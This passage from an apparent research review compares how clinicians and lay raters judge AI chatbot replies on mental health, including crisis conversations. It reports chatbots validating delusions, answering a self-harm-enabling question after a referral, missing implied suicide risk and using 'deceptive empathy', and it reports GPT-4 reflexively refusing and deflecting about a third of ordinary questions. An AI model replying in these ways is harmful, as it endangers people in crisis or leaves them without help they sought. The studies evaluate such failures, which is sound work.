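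| Raters | Favoured ChatGPT | Favoured the professional | Mixed or no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| Professionals | 42% | 35% | 23% |

The young people clearly favoured ChatGPT, while the professionals showed no reliable preference. However, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and 31 professionals are too few to tell whether the groups really differ.

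There is stronger evidence that young people prefer the AI replies than that professionals have no preference. In Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad's *AI Aversion?* (2026), 440 people aged 17 to 21 rated answers to questions from the same service. Those who did not know the source rated ChatGPT's answers higher than the professionals' for validation, relevance, clarity and usefulness, but those who knew it favoured the professionals' answers.

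The groups in the earlier study differed more in their comments. Among the professionals, 84% were bothered by at least one problem with an answer, compared with 49% of the young people. The professionals more often complained that ChatGPT's answers were too factual (23% versus 9%), were too detailed or hard to take in (16% versus 1%), or brought up medical diagnoses (13% versus 2%). The young people more often praised ChatGPT for concrete advice (43% versus 26%).

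Some of this may reflect professionals' habit of looking for faults, since they also complained more about the length and detail of the human answers. They were also judging colleagues' work in a house style they knew. The blinding may also have made ChatGPT's answers look somewhat worse. To hide the source, Skjuve and colleagues removed disclaimers such as "As an AI, I cannot provide a diagnosis", and one professional praised an answer for making that point.

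Skjuve and colleagues also cite a study of questions about sleep. Lay people found ChatGPT's answers more empathic and more helpful than those of sleep specialists, while professionals found them more empathic but less helpful. The professionals' ratings follow the same pattern as the clinicians' blind ratings, and this study adds a lay group for comparison.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, found closer agreement between clinicians and the public. They took questions from CounselChat, a public website where licensed therapists answer strangers, and had ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama answer them. 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists rated the AI answers higher than the CounselChat therapists' answers for clarity, support, respect and overall appeal. The therapist raters also found the AI answers more acceptable "from a professional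 perspective".

That last rating is a direct judgment of clinical appropriateness, so it is stronger evidence than another empathy score. However, the researchers had screened every answer for harm beforehand, which would have removed the answers that therapists were most likely to reject. The sample of 23 therapists was also too small to model how the two groups differed.

The therapists liked the answers, but most would not recommend a chatbot to patients. About a quarter would recommend one for general information, and 4% were at least somewhat likely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy. The public was also cautious, with 76% preferring to take a mental health question to a human therapist. These views are compatible with high ratings, because a therapist can approve of one answer without trusting the chatbot to give good answers in general.

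### A hundred professionals and four sets of answers

The largest set of clinician ratings comes from *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose 100 CounselChat questions on 20 topics, including grief, parenting and eating disorders. For each question, they collected the site's top-voted therapist answer and one answer from each of three models. They told the models to act as a professional therapist writing a single reply, and capped all answers at 250 words.

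One hundred mental health professionals rated the answers. Five of them rated each answer, for a total of 2,000 evaluations. They did not know that AI had written any of the answers. Most were licensed counsellors, social workers or psychologists, but some were still training or working under supervision.

| Author | Overall (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Specificity (1–5) | Factual accuracy (1–4) | Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | Contains advice needing a licence |
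|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.63 | 3.70 | 1.36 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 3.46 | 3.53 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 1.64 | 8% |
| Online therapists | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.29 | 2.92 | 2.56 | 17% |

The professionals put the therapists' replies last overall. The therapists also scored worst on toxicity, which here includes dismissive or stigmatising language. They wrote about three-quarters of the sentences that at least two raters marked as false or toxic.

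The professionals rated Gemini well above the therapists overall but gave the two almost the same rating for empathy, so they must have valued something besides empathy in Gemini's answers, perhaps accuracy.

The raters agreed closely, with alpha values between 0.72 and 0.83. The experts in earlier sections agreed much less on subtler questions, such as whether a reply endorses the user's account. Agreement is easier when replies differ in quality as much as these did.

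### Recurring faults

Li and colleagues also asked the raters to explain their scores, and used GPT-4.1 to sort the explanations for answers that scored 2 or lower. The most common complaint about Llama was that it overgeneralised or made assumptions without enough context (66.7% of its low-scoring answers). This was also the most common complaint about the therapists (46.7%), followed by an unsuitable tone, such as a dismissive one (36.1%). Raters most often called GPT-4's low-scoring answers unconstructive (49.3%) and Gemini's unempathetic (44.1%). These percentages cover only low-scoring answers, so they don't show how common each fault was overall.

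Making assumptions without context includes some of what Chi and colleagues call endorsement, such as stating another person's motives as fact. Clinicians evidently object to such assumptions in other therapists' answers as well as in AI's.

About a third of GPT-4's answers declined to help and told the person to consult a professional. This probably kept its share of advice needing a licence down to 7%, since a refusal contains no such advice, but it may also be why raters found so many of its answers unconstructive.

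To test particular faults, Li and colleagues had ten of the professionals write 120 realistic questions designed to provoke them, 20 for each of six faults. Five other professionals then checked the answers of nine models. The table shows how often five of those models committed the fault that a question targeted:

| Targeted fault | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
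|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives specific medication | 0% | 47% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Suggests a therapy technique | 20% | 85% | 65% | 50% | 26% |
| Speculates about symptoms | 45% | 60% | 45% | 37% | 25% |
| Is judgmental | 25% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Is apathetic | 20% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Makes unsupported assumptions | 35% | 15% | 25% | 25% | 35% |

GPT-5 was less judgmental than GPT-4 and made fewer unsupported assumptions, but it recommended treatment much more often. A rater who values warmth and practical help might therefore see an improvement where these professionals recorded more violations. Each fault was tested with about 20 questions, so one answer changes its rate by about five percentage points. The questions were designed to provoke these faults, so GPT-5 would presumably suggest therapy techniques less often in ordinary use.

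### Is a therapy technique a clinical failure?

The 85% figure depends on the rubric, which counts therapeutic guidance as a fault if only a licensed professional should give it. The raters flagged suggestions of CBT or mindfulness on the grounds that a professional should adapt such techniques to the person and supervise their use.

Some suggestions that break this rule are probably harmless. If someone can't sleep before a presentation, a reply might suggest slow breathing and writing down their worries, as many self-help books do. It would be riskier to tell someone with flashbacks after an assault to relive the memory in detail every night, alone. Both replies count as the same fault under a yes-or-no label. Li and colleagues chose that format because severity is hard to score consistently.

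The professionals disagreed even on a yes-or-no question. On a set of 64 answers scored by raters at every level of experience, those with one to three years of counselling experience saw advice needing a licence in 19% of cases, while those with five to ten years saw it in 2%. Across all the answers, raters copied out about 450 sentences as examples of such advice, but a second rater picked the same sentence only about one time in seven. The Norwegian professionals, meanwhile, sometimes praised answers for giving concrete tips on managing anxiety.

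A strict rule is still defensible, because a chatbot that answers a stranger once cannot tell whether the person has a more serious condition and will not learn whether the exercise made things worse. But the 85% is better read as how often GPT-5 broke that rule than as how often it gave bad advice.

The 47% for medication is more worrying because the right drug depends on a person's medical history and what else they take. But mentioning a type of antidepressant to discuss with a doctor is very different from telling someone to start taking it.

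The rule fits the human answers especially poorly, because licensed therapists wrote them. If 17% of those answers were a problem, the reason was that the therapists were advising someone they had never assessed.

### Whether forum answers represent therapists' work

Llama's large lead over the therapists may have more to do with how therapists write on CounselChat than with how they practice therapy. The therapists posted under their own names, and some linked to their own websites, so they may have been writing partly to attract clients. They couldn't assess the person they were answering, and they probably had little reason to spend long on a reply. Wang and colleagues, who used the same website, warn that its answers may not reflect professional standards.

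Li and colleagues tried to deal with uneven quality by choosing the answer with the most votes. But votes only show that visitors liked an answer better than the others under the same question, and there may have been few others. The researchers also excluded answers over 250 words, which may have removed some of the more careful ones.

The CBT study tested a closely related Llama model against therapists doing a familiar task. On five-point scales of overall quality, Llama scored 4.29 and humans 2.60 on the forum questions, while Llama scored 4.00 and humans 3.96 on the CBT messages. The comparison is rough because the raters and messages differed, but it suggests that most of Llama's lead on the forum questions came from weak human answers.

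The clinicians' low score for top-voted answers is weak evidence that clinicians and lay people disagree, even if the voters were mostly lay people. The voters never saw the AI answers, and the clinicians never saw the answers that received fewer votes.

### Over several messages

A therapist's first reply is often a question, and its value depends on what comes next. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), Scholich, Barr and colleagues used scripted conversations to see how therapists and chatbots would continue. They wrote two scenarios of five or six messages each. The first was about a conflict between a girlfriend and family, and the second was about depression and social anxiety and ended in a crisis. Seventeen licensed therapists and seven chatbots answered each message in turn. Two researchers then used a checklist of therapists'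 techniques to label what each reply did.

| Average uses across both scenarios | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the person to elaborate | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Making suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirming something the person did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassuring | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Naming the person's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The therapists wrote about 390 words in total and the chatbots about 1,410. Longer replies have more room for every technique, which may explain part of the chatbots' lead in suggestions and reassurance. The chatbots' shortage of questions is more striking because they had more room to ask them.

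The therapists then read and commented on conversations with three of the chatbots. They praised the chatbots for validating feelings and reflecting them back, much as lay raters do. But they thought the chatbots gave generic advice before learning enough about the person. One compared a chatbot's directive style to that of a trainee eager to help. The same therapist pointed out that advice to reason with a father might be useless in some traditional families, and that the person might stop talking if the chatbot seemed not to understand this.

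One therapist also objected to a reply in which the chatbot Pi clearly took the user's side. Pi had told him that it was unfortunate his girlfriend "reacted with anger and threats", and that he deserved someone who respected him. The therapist called this unfair to the girlfriend without more information. Clinicians did not always agree. When chatbots suggested that a user might have social anxiety, half the therapists liked the wording and half thought it sounded like a diagnosis.

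The therapists knew they were reading chatbots' replies, which may have led them to judge them more harshly. The script also continued the same way whatever anyone wrote, so the therapists' questions went unanswered. The study therefore shows that therapists ask more questions, but not that this led to better help.

Another study had clinicians look for faults in longer exchanges. According to NR Times' *Study reveals ethical risks of using AI for mental health*, seven trained peer counsellors held sessions with AI models acting as CBT therapists, and three licensed clinical psychologists reviewed transcripts of simulated chats. The Debrief's *AI Therapists* reports 137 sessions and 15 recurring ethical violations, including generic advice and poor collaboration. One category was "deceptive empathy", in which a chatbot uses phrases such as "I understand" to suggest a connection it doesn't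 have. A lay rater might well reward the same phrase. Because the study looked for faults in AI sessions, it doesn't show how often human counsellors make the same mistakes.

### Whole sessions on a therapist's scale

In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (2026), Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues gave 65 university students with mild or moderate distress, such as worry or perfectionism, a 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. A second model, running in the background, prompted the chatbot to move to each new stage of the session. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, a 66-point scale made for human therapists, on which a score of 40 counts as competent.

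The chatbot reached the threshold score of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). The human average is barely above the threshold, so many human sessions probably fell short too.

The overall gap was small (d = −0.30) and may not reflect a real difference in skill. Therapists scored about the same as the chatbot in the six human studies that the researchers judged high-quality, and lower than the chatbot in five of medium quality. The chatbot's overall deficit must therefore come from the remaining studies.

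The average also obscures the fact that the chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but worse on techniques specific to CBT. It had trouble identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them to work things out for themselves, and adapting its approach to the individual. Someone rating the warmth of a few messages would see its strengths but miss most of these weaknesses.

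The comparison with human therapists was indirect. Those therapists had treated different people with different problems, the raters knew they were scoring a chatbot, and the scale was designed for recordings in which raters can hear a therapist's voice. Herbener told Dolan that measuring a chatbot's competence may require new scales that account for its tendency to affirm users too much, since treatment can involve challenging a client's beliefs.

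The most direct evidence that experience changes people's judgment of whole sessions comes from *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy*. The researchers collected 103 simulated CBT sessions in which human or AI therapists treated clients played by AI, and had two groups rate the transcripts blind. Raters with some experience of therapy could reliably tell which therapists were AI and disliked them, while raters without it could not tell and preferred the AI.

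The experienced raters may have disliked the AI sessions because they noticed clinical faults, or because they recognised that the therapist was an AI. The study cannot fully separate these explanations, since people disliked sessions when they believed the therapist was an AI. Experience of therapy is also a looser standard than a clinical licence. But the split is much larger than in the studies of single replies, where clinicians and lay people mostly gave similar overall scores. Asking clinicians which of two short replies they prefer may therefore add little to lay ratings. Their training seems to matter more when they have to name a reply's faults or judge where a conversation is going.

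## What do clinicians find wrong when users are in crisis?

Chatbots' most persistent fault in a crisis is comforting and advising people without finding out how much danger they are in. Recent models nearly always sound supportive and usually recognise a risk, but they vary widely in how well they ask about it. Older models also went along with delusions. It is less clear whether the newest ones do, because the largest recent evaluation excluded psychosis.

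### What clinicians expect of a reply

A person in crisis may be suicidal, psychotic, manic or in danger from someone else. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It can involve delusions, which are beliefs that contrary evidence doesn't change, and hallucinations, such as hearing voices nobody else hears. Mania is a period of extreme energy and confidence, in which people may sleep very little and take risks they later regret.

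In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) compiled the main elements of good care from ten guidelines and therapy manuals that US and UK health bodies publish or recommend. By these standards, therapists should not enable suicidal thinking, agree with delusions, reinforce hallucinations or encourage mania. They should challenge a client's thinking where appropriate and arrange hospital care when necessary.

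Clinicians also need to ask about risk. For *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) worked with a panel that included clinicians and people who had received therapy to define what this involves. A good helper notices indirect signs such as hopelessness or isolation, then asks how immediate the danger is, what is making it worse and what protects the person. A chatbot has to ask to find out whether someone has passing thoughts of death but no plan or intends to act tonight, because the two need different help.

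Suppose someone writes that they have found a new home for their dog, repaid their debts, and feel calm for the first time in months. They may have come through a bad year or be preparing to die, so a clinician would ask directly whether they have been thinking about suicide.

When someone has a delusion, a clinician can take their fear seriously without accepting their explanation for it. If someone believes that the neighbours are putting thoughts into their head, the clinician can say "That sounds frightening", whereas saying "They have no right to do that to you" would imply that the neighbours are doing it.

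### Two early results that conflict

Moore and colleagues wrote ten test messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. Each message had a yes-or-no question for grading the reply. In one message, the user believed they were dead, and a reply passed if it told them they were probably alive. GPT-4o graded the replies, after a mental health practitioner and a computer scientist had checked that people could apply the questions consistently.

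Sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time, even with a prompt that summarised the clinical guidelines and greatly improved their replies. Five chatbots already available to the public for therapy did so about 50% of the time. The models did well on mania and replied appropriately to about 80% of the messages about suicidal thoughts. They did worst on delusions, where GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately about 45% of the time.

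The researchers also tested for stigma by describing people with depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence and asking each model questions such as whether it would work closely with them. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. These answers are weak evidence of how a chatbot would treat a user, especially since one question was about letting the person marry into the family.

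The figures for single symptoms also call for caution, because two messages cannot represent everything that people with delusions say. But the messages were realistic enough for therapists to respond well to nearly all of them, so the models' lower scores are hard to dismiss.

*Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor* (Barabas, Novotny and colleagues, 2025) found a much better result with an older model. In 2023, junior doctors and psychologists at a Swiss psychiatric clinic, 20 in total, played patients in crisis and chatted with ChatGPT-3.5. They rated the appropriateness of its replies 8.4 out of 10 on average, with 9.0 for adjustment disorder (a strong reaction to a stressful event), 8.4 for depression and 7.7 for psychosis. Two commented that a paranoid patient might not trust the chatbot's advice.

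Barabas and colleagues' participants gave each chat a single score for appropriateness, so a pleasant and mostly sensible conversation could score well despite a serious omission. Moore and colleagues instead checked each reply for one particular error. A clinician playing a patient also knows what a helper needs to hear and may say it more plainly than a real patient would.

The Swiss sample was small, with six or seven people per scenario if the groups were about equal. Most participants had only a few years of training. The scores for depression had a standard deviation of 2.9 around an average of 8.4, so at least one person must have thought the replies very poor. Still, the study is evidence that clinicians can think well of a chatbot after a simulated crisis, much as they do after reading single replies to ordinary messages.

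### How newer models score

Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models in simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. They ran most models with several prompts and reasoning settings, for a total of 125 configurations. GPT-4o played the users in 200 cases, which involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or none of these risks. Some cases drew on accounts by people who had lived through such problems.

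Six clinicians, some of them trainees, rated 151 conversations to set the standard. A GPT-4o judge then scored the 125 configurations. The table shows three of the seven skills, scored from 0 to 100:

| Skill | Average | Lowest configuration | Highest configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive conversation | 99.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Clinical judgement: recognising and interpreting risk | 99.8 | 77.0 | 100 |
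| Risk exploration: asking about the risk | 79.9 | 22.1 | 93.1 |

Nearly every model was supportive, and the models differed mainly in how well they asked about risk. A rater who looked only for warmth could therefore hardly have told the safer models from the rest.

A combined-risk score covers clinical judgement and risk exploration. The next table gives each model's best combined-risk score and its overall score in the same configuration:

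| Model | Combined risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.1 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 91.1 | 98.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.3 | 95.7 |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro | 70.3 | 89.8 |

Grok 4.20 scored almost as well overall as Claude Fable 5 but five points lower on risk. Even the combined score makes the weaker models look better than they are, because it seems to be roughly the average of risk exploration and clinical judgement, and clinical judgement scores are nearly always close to 100. GPT-4o mini's 85 therefore probably reflects a score of about 70 for risk exploration.

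Prompting the models to be a warm source of emotional support made little difference to the combined-risk score on average. The score rose in 24 of 61 comparisons and fell in 37. Giving models more time to reason did not help on average either.

The near-perfect scores may overstate how well the models did. The judge's ratings exactly matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, but a judge that gave every conversation a pass would also often match them on skills such as support, where nearly every conversation passes. On risk exploration, where replies varied more, the judge matched them 87.0% of the time. One of the two lead researchers is also chief technology officer of Kivira Health, which helped fund the work.

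### Five kinds of failure

These invented examples show the main ways a crisis reply can go wrong. The last column is a guess based on how lay raters judge ordinary replies, because none of the crisis evaluations in this section measured lay people's preferences.

| Failure | Example | Likely impression on a lay reader |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an implied risk | The person who gave away their dog reads: "I'm so happy you've found some peace." | Warm |
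| Validating a false belief | Someone who thinks the neighbours control their thoughts reads: "You deserve to feel safe from them." | Warm and loyal |
| Giving tips without asking anything | Someone who says there is no point in going on reads kind words and six ways to sleep better | Warm and helpful |
| Referring too early | Someone who admits to feeling hopeless reads only: "Please contact a mental health professional." | Cold |
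| Declining over a long conversation | After two hours, someone whose plans have become more definite reads the same reassurance as at the start | Warm, if the reader sees only the last reply |

Chatbots can miss a risk that the user only implies. One of Moore and colleagues' test messages mentions a recent loss and then asks a factual question that would be harmless from most people, but whose answer could help this person harm themselves. When the researchers put the message into a real therapy transcript, GPT-4o said it was sorry, suggested contacting a professional, and then answered the question. A lay reader might easily approve of the sympathy and the referral without noticing that the answer was dangerous.

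Newer models seem better at detecting risk, given their K-Bench scores for clinical judgement. But the simulated users in K-Bench revealed more as the conversation went on, which gave models more chances to detect risk than they would get with someone who drops one hint and then leaves.

**Validating a false belief.** Moore and colleagues sent Noni, a chatbot on a therapy platform, a message from someone who believed they were dead. Noni replied, "It seems like you're experiencing some difficult feelings after passing away," and asked the person to say more. Good listeners also name feelings and invite people to talk, but this reply treated the person's death as real.

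Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied replies to users with psychosis in more detail in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*. They turned published case descriptions into 16 messages and collected replies from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1. They worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to develop seven yes-or-no criteria, including whether a reply validates a delusion, embellishes it or fails to suggest professional help.

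In one message, a user claimed to have the power to grant wishes and described green shadows that wanted to kill them. Llama's reply called the powers "a gift" and suggested building a "physical or metaphysical barrier" against the attackers. Reese and colleagues point out that someone who follows this advice might isolate themselves or come to physical harm.

Most lay readers would probably notice something wrong with that reply. They would have more trouble spotting a problem when the delusion could be true, such as a belief that colleagues are reading the user's messages. Replies that take the user's side in such cases resemble the endorsement that lay raters often failed to notice in ordinary conflicts.

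The study does not show how often each model failed, since Reese and colleagues were mainly testing whether LLMs could do the scoring. Their two human raters had no clinical training but agreed well with each other (kappa = 0.80), so untrained people may spot these faults if given precise criteria. A majority vote of three LLM judges matched the human consensus almost perfectly on missing referrals (0.97) but poorly on embellished delusions (0.34).

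**Giving tips without asking anything**

For *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 608 messages in which Chinese internet users described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or despair. Human raters with mental health backgrounds, including licensed counsellors, scored 800 replies from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on empathy, practical ways to cope, exploring the person's concerns, checking for risk, and suggesting outside help.

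The researchers then used GPT-4o as a judge to apply the same criteria to the full set of messages. It found empathy in 90% of GPT-4o's replies and 93% of DeepSeek's, and a suggestion of outside help in 93% of GPT-4o's and 88% of DeepSeek's. But only 19% of GPT-4o's replies and 54% of DeepSeek's explored what was troubling the person.

Two smaller models trained specifically for counselling did far worse overall. One of them, EmoLLM, explored the person's concerns in 81% of its replies but never suggested outside help. Its replies averaged 44 Chinese characters, so it seems to have learned to give short, exploratory replies but not how to respond to danger.

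The judge was more lenient than the human raters, so the true figures may be lower. In one example, a 13-year-old wrote about harming herself at night. DeepSeek called this a serious sign and recommended a counsellor. The judge credited it with assessing risk, even though it had not asked about her safety, as the study's criteria require.

Advice can be appropriate in a crisis, since a person who is panicking may need a way to calm down before they can answer questions. It becomes a fault when the chatbot bases its tips on an unchecked assumption about how serious the situation is.

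A correct referral can come too early and end a conversation that was keeping someone in touch with help. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a psychiatrist describes a safe reply "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Lay raters would probably dislike such a reply too, so their preferences seem more likely to help with this failure than with the others.

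Chatbots can also make the opposite mistake and refer users too late. Barabas and colleagues cite work by Heston, who found that chatbots tended to delay sending suicidal users to a human. K-Bench doesn't show which mistake is more common now, because some conversations reached the 20-turn limit before the chatbot could suggest further help. The researchers also did not deduct points for steps the chatbot had not reached.

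Vowels and colleagues describe how a chatbot can begin well and then get worse over a long conversation, for example by repeating reassurance as the danger grows or never returning to an ambiguous remark. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) used simulated users designed to provoke harmful replies, and found failures that built up over several turns and that single-reply tests would miss.

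Long conversations do not always make replies worse. When Moore and colleagues inserted their test messages after 50 or more turns of real therapy, the models did slightly better than without this context. But the earlier turns came from human therapists, which gave the models a good example to follow. A chatbot that has been agreeing with someone for two hours has its own earlier replies as the example instead.

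### OpenAI's clinician review

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes an October update to GPT-5. More than 170 clinicians helped develop the update, for instance by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult messages to compare the new model with GPT-4o and other earlier models. OpenAI also used automated tests to compare it with the previous version of GPT-5.

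| Type of conversation | Replies reviewed | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o | Automated test: previous GPT-5 | Automated test: new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The automated columns show how often a model behaved as OpenAI wanted. The improvement looks larger there than in the clinicians' results, but the two sets of figures are based on different comparison models and conversations.

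The clinicians' percentages are relative reductions. A 52% reduction could mean that undesired replies fell from 40 in 100 to about 19, or from 4 in 100 to about 2. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause failures, so neither set of results shows how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The company also defined the desired behaviour, with clinicians' advice, and tested its own product.

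OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI has a very large number of users, so even a low failure rate would affect many people.

In the October update, OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations, based on a difficult test set. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes further work on risks that become clear only over time. An innocent-looking request can mean something different if the user expressed despair an hour earlier, or in another chat the week before. OpenAI now has a separate model write short, temporary notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations.

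In OpenAI's internal tests, safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. Safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% when the warning signs were spread across separate conversations on these subjects. Clinicians advised on the design, but the tests were not a new clinician review. Without the starting rates, readers cannot tell how many unsafe replies remain.

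### How far clinicians agree

In OpenAI's review, clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If about half the replies were undesirable, kappa would be roughly 0.4 to 0.5, and it would be lower if the split were less even.

Jafari and colleagues found much weaker agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about problems such as psychosis, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. They had a 90-minute training session and scored eight qualities from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 for whether a reply made clear the limits of AI to 0.30 for active listening. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor.

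Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists applied different standards. The most lenient asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help. The strictest emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, and wanted a chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of them a 2 for making the limits of AI clear. When the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4 on that scale, the strictest almost always gave a 2.

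The psychiatrists agreed more closely on most questions than the low correlations suggest. An intraclass correlation falls when the replies are similar in quality, because raters then have few real differences to agree on. On average, individual scores were about half a point from the three psychiatrists' mean.

Jafari and colleagues also emphasise that disagreement was greatest where safety mattered most. The average distance from the mean was 0.60 points for replies about both hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. This difference is real but small on a five-point scale.

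The researchers' account of the strictest psychiatrist is harder to interpret. They say 5 was the best score on every scale, but they read this psychiatrist's average harm scores of more than 4.7 as signs of greater danger. If 5 did mean best, the psychiatrist thought the replies were safe but inadequate.

Clinicians seem to agree more when the questions are more specific. K-Bench's clinicians practised on five conversations with individual feedback, and most of the questions they answered were about observable behaviour, such as whether the chatbot had asked about protective factors. They agreed exactly on 89.4% of the items about the chatbot's performance, but their agreement fell to 65.7% when they judged whether a user's suicide risk was absent, low, high or imminent. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) also reports that clinicians were generally consistent when they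 used a detailed rubric to rate simulated conversations about suicide.

A precise rubric can hide disagreement about what makes a good reply, because it decides the question in advance. OpenAI gives an example of a good reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. ChatGPT gently says that no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises, suggests a professional or a crisis line, and asks what feels most frightening.

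That reply would do well under Moore and colleagues' approach to delusions, because it corrects the false belief. By Reese and colleagues' criteria, it has three faults: it challenges the delusion, gives advice beyond a referral, and encourages the user to keep talking. They argue that a challenge may lead the person to look for evidence to defend the belief, but they also cite guidance that clinicians should help patients re-evaluate such beliefs. Therapists usually do that over many sessions, once the patient trusts them. The strictest psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study would probably also have marked the reply down, because ChatGPT never reminds the user that it is an AI.

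## Do the replies people prefer leave them better off?

The replies people prefer do not reliably leave them better off. Clients who feel understood by a human therapist tend to improve more, though it is unclear how much of the improvement that feeling causes. In the largest chatbot trials, friendlier chatbots and more personal conversations did not improve wellbeing weeks later. Chatbots built to deliver a treatment have done better, but they were tested against comparisons that were easier to beat.

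### What a study has to measure

Most of the studies in earlier sections ended once someone had rated a reply. To find out whether a well-liked reply helps, researchers need the same person to rate the reply or conversation and later report their distress, symptoms or behaviour. They also need a measure from before the conversation, since people who start out well will probably still be well at the end.

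Studies also need a comparison group, because someone who writes to a chatbot on the worst night of a break-up will probably feel better in three weeks whatever it replies. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, participants found a chatbot emotionally validating, and their symptoms of depression and anxiety fell. The study had no control group, so they may have improved without the chatbot's help.

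Ratings and outcomes can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to the reply. A cheerful person may rate every reply highly and recover quickly from most things. A stronger test is to randomly assign people to one of two versions of a chatbot, then check whether the higher-rated version also leaves people better off.

### Feeling understood by a therapist

Studies of human therapy mostly test whether clients who report more empathy from their therapists improve more. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). The empathy ratings came from clients, therapists or outside observers. Clients' ratings predicted outcome best, according to the mental health website Mad in America. Tests of how accurately therapists could guess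 what a client thought or felt predicted outcome less well than any of these ratings.

A correlation of 0.28 means that empathy ratings account for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of clients who report above-average empathy will improve more than average, compared with 41% of the rest. This difference is meaningful across a clinic, but empathy ratings are a poor predictor of how any one client will do.

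The correlation doesn't show that empathy caused the improvement. Clients who are getting better may give their therapist credit for understanding them. Clients who talk openly may be both easier to understand and more likely to recover. Elliott and colleagues accept that empathy may depend on the client as much as on the therapist.

*A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance* offers some evidence on this from young people in treatment for mental health problems or addiction. The alliance is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on what the therapy is for. Therapists whose clients generally rated the alliance highly did not have better results, but clients who rated it higher than their therapist's other clients did better, perhaps because they and the therapist were a good match or because they were more hopeful to begin with. A chatbot style that most people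 like is closer to the generally popular therapist, so its popularity may be weak evidence that it helps.

Counts of empathic sentences predict outcomes even less well than ratings of empathy do. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients. A reflection is a reply meant to show understanding, such as "You're tired of always being the one who apologises." They found a correlation of about 0.02 between how often therapists used reflections and how well sessions or treatments went.

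These counts did not account for the quality of the reflections. In one transcript, a therapist makes an ambitious guess about why a client feels like a failure. The client sighs, says nothing for almost nine seconds, and then says "no", but the guess still counts as a reflection. Therapists may also reflect more when a client is struggling, which could hide a real benefit. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about chatbots that paraphrase and validate in nearly every reply.

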